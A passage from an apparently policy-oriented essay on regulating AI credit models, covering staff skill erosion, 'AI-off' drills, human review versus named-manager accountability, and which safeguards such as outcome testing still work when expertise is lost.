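EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, another of the replies that the FSB (2026) published in August, directly addresses skill erosion. It points out that the FSB assumes firms can return to manual work if a supplier fails, but that the FSB's practices on human oversight and suppliers don't cover whether staff still have the skills to do so. EthicAI also warns that many firms may lose the same skills at once because they use similar systems. It is right about the gap in the FSB's practices, though it sells AI assurance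 and would benefit from more testing.

Its proposed remedy is an "AI-off" drill, in which staff do important work without the system. Our car lender, which gets 5,000 applications a month, could hide the score on 100 of them. Reviewing those at half an hour each would take 50 hours a month. The lender would quickly learn how many applications its staff could handle, but to find out how well they judged the applications, it would have to wait for repayments or use old files with known outcomes. A supervisor could ask for the results without knowing how to underwrite a loan.

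### The dispute over the human in the loop

Supervisors disagree about how much to rely on a person checking each decision. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

One argument for individual review is that a person can notice facts about the applicant that the system doesn't record, such as the severance payment in the German interviews. Review can also prevent harm, whereas a manager is usually held responsible after the applicant has lost the loan. In field experiments, professional loan evaluators sometimes improved on an algorithm.

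The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has drafted guidance on such review. As EthicAI summarises it, the reviewer must understand the system, have the authority to change the result and look at every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. If the review falls short, the decision legally counts as solely automated, and the applicant gains the right to receive information, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision.

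The case for overall accountability is that human review is expensive to do properly and easy to fake. Three underwriters working 130 hours a month each would have less than five minutes for each of the car lender's 5,000 applications. The lender could report that a person had approved every loan, but reviewers this hurried would mostly defer to the model. Their involvement might still win customers' trust, as it did at the German savings bank. A firm may also blame the reviewer for a fault that only the developers could have found.

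Under the UK's rules for senior managers in finance, regulators can penalise individuals who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. This gives a named senior manager a personal reason to pay for whichever control works best, and the manager is free to choose it. For example, the manager might choose 500 careful reviews a month over 5,000 hurried ones.

One weakness of holding managers accountable is that they depend on what others tell them. AXA Rosenberg's chief executive learned of the error five months after an employee had found it. A manager can also meet the formal requirements by collecting reports from people who understand the model no better. If a fault goes undetected, nobody can hold the manager responsible for it.

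The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The FSB lists human approval of every decision as one form of oversight, along with periodic intervention, switches that stop the system, and appeals by customers. It wants overseers to have the ability, authority and incentive to step in, and holds people ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. EthicAI suggests that in critical cases reviewers should form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This would take longer but keep reviewers in practice.

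### Which safeguards survive a loss of expertise

Regulators have other safeguards besides human review and accountability. Supporters of explanations can argue that explanations let applicants correct errors and staff notice absurd reasons, while the lender keeps the more accurate model. FinRegLab (2026) lists fewer mistaken refusals among the benefits of machine learning in lending, and those benefits go to applicants as well as banks. Supporters of interpretable models reply that a lender should not have to trust a second piece of software to understand the first, and they can point to the accurate but readable model from the FICO competition.

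Outcome testing does not require knowing how the model works, and a lender can apply the same tests to its loan officers. The FSB adds that firms should, where possible, decide what counts as acceptable performance before they see the results, which makes it harder to excuse bad results afterwards.

The safeguards depend on different people, so they fail in different ways when those people leave.

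| Safeguard | If nobody can judge a loan | If nobody understands the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Reviewers mostly approve what the model recommends | Reviewers can catch errors in the file, but may count the same fact twice |
| Explanations | The lender can send reasons, but nobody spots an absurd one | Nobody can choose the right tool or test its answers |
| Interpretable model | Staff can check the sums, but not whether the rule makes sense | A newcomer can learn the model fairly quickly |
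| Outcome testing | Still finds excess defaults, though late | Still raises alarms, but nobody can trace the cause |
| Named responsibility | Someone still has a reason to hire experts | The same, but the manager can't judge the experts' reports |

Outcome testing remains the most usable check when expertise is lost, because comparing a predicted default rate of 5% with an actual rate of 8% takes little knowledge of lending or models. It is also the slowest check, and it usually misses wrongful refusals. Interpretable models don't prevent skills from fading, as the AccComp case suggests, but they make expertise in models quicker to rebuild. Holding a named person responsible works only if there are still experts to hire.

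Supervisors can lack expertise too. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is trying to help with Project Noor. The FSB describes it as a prototype, developed with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the UK's FCA and the Saudi Central Bank, that will let supervisors examine banks' models with their own explanation tools. Supervisors would no longer have to accept a bank's explanation of its own model. They would still have to choose a suitable tool and recognise when its output is unreliable, so Noor could make a few experts more productive but not replace them.

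A supervisor could also compare lenders by sending the same 1,000 invented applications to ten banks and looking for answers that stand out. If nine banks approve most of the nurses on temporary contracts and the tenth refuses nearly all of them, the supervisor can ask the tenth bank why, without having examined any of the models. That bank may have a good reason, or may even be the only one that is right. If all ten banks buy their model from the same supplier, the comparison would show nothing unusual.
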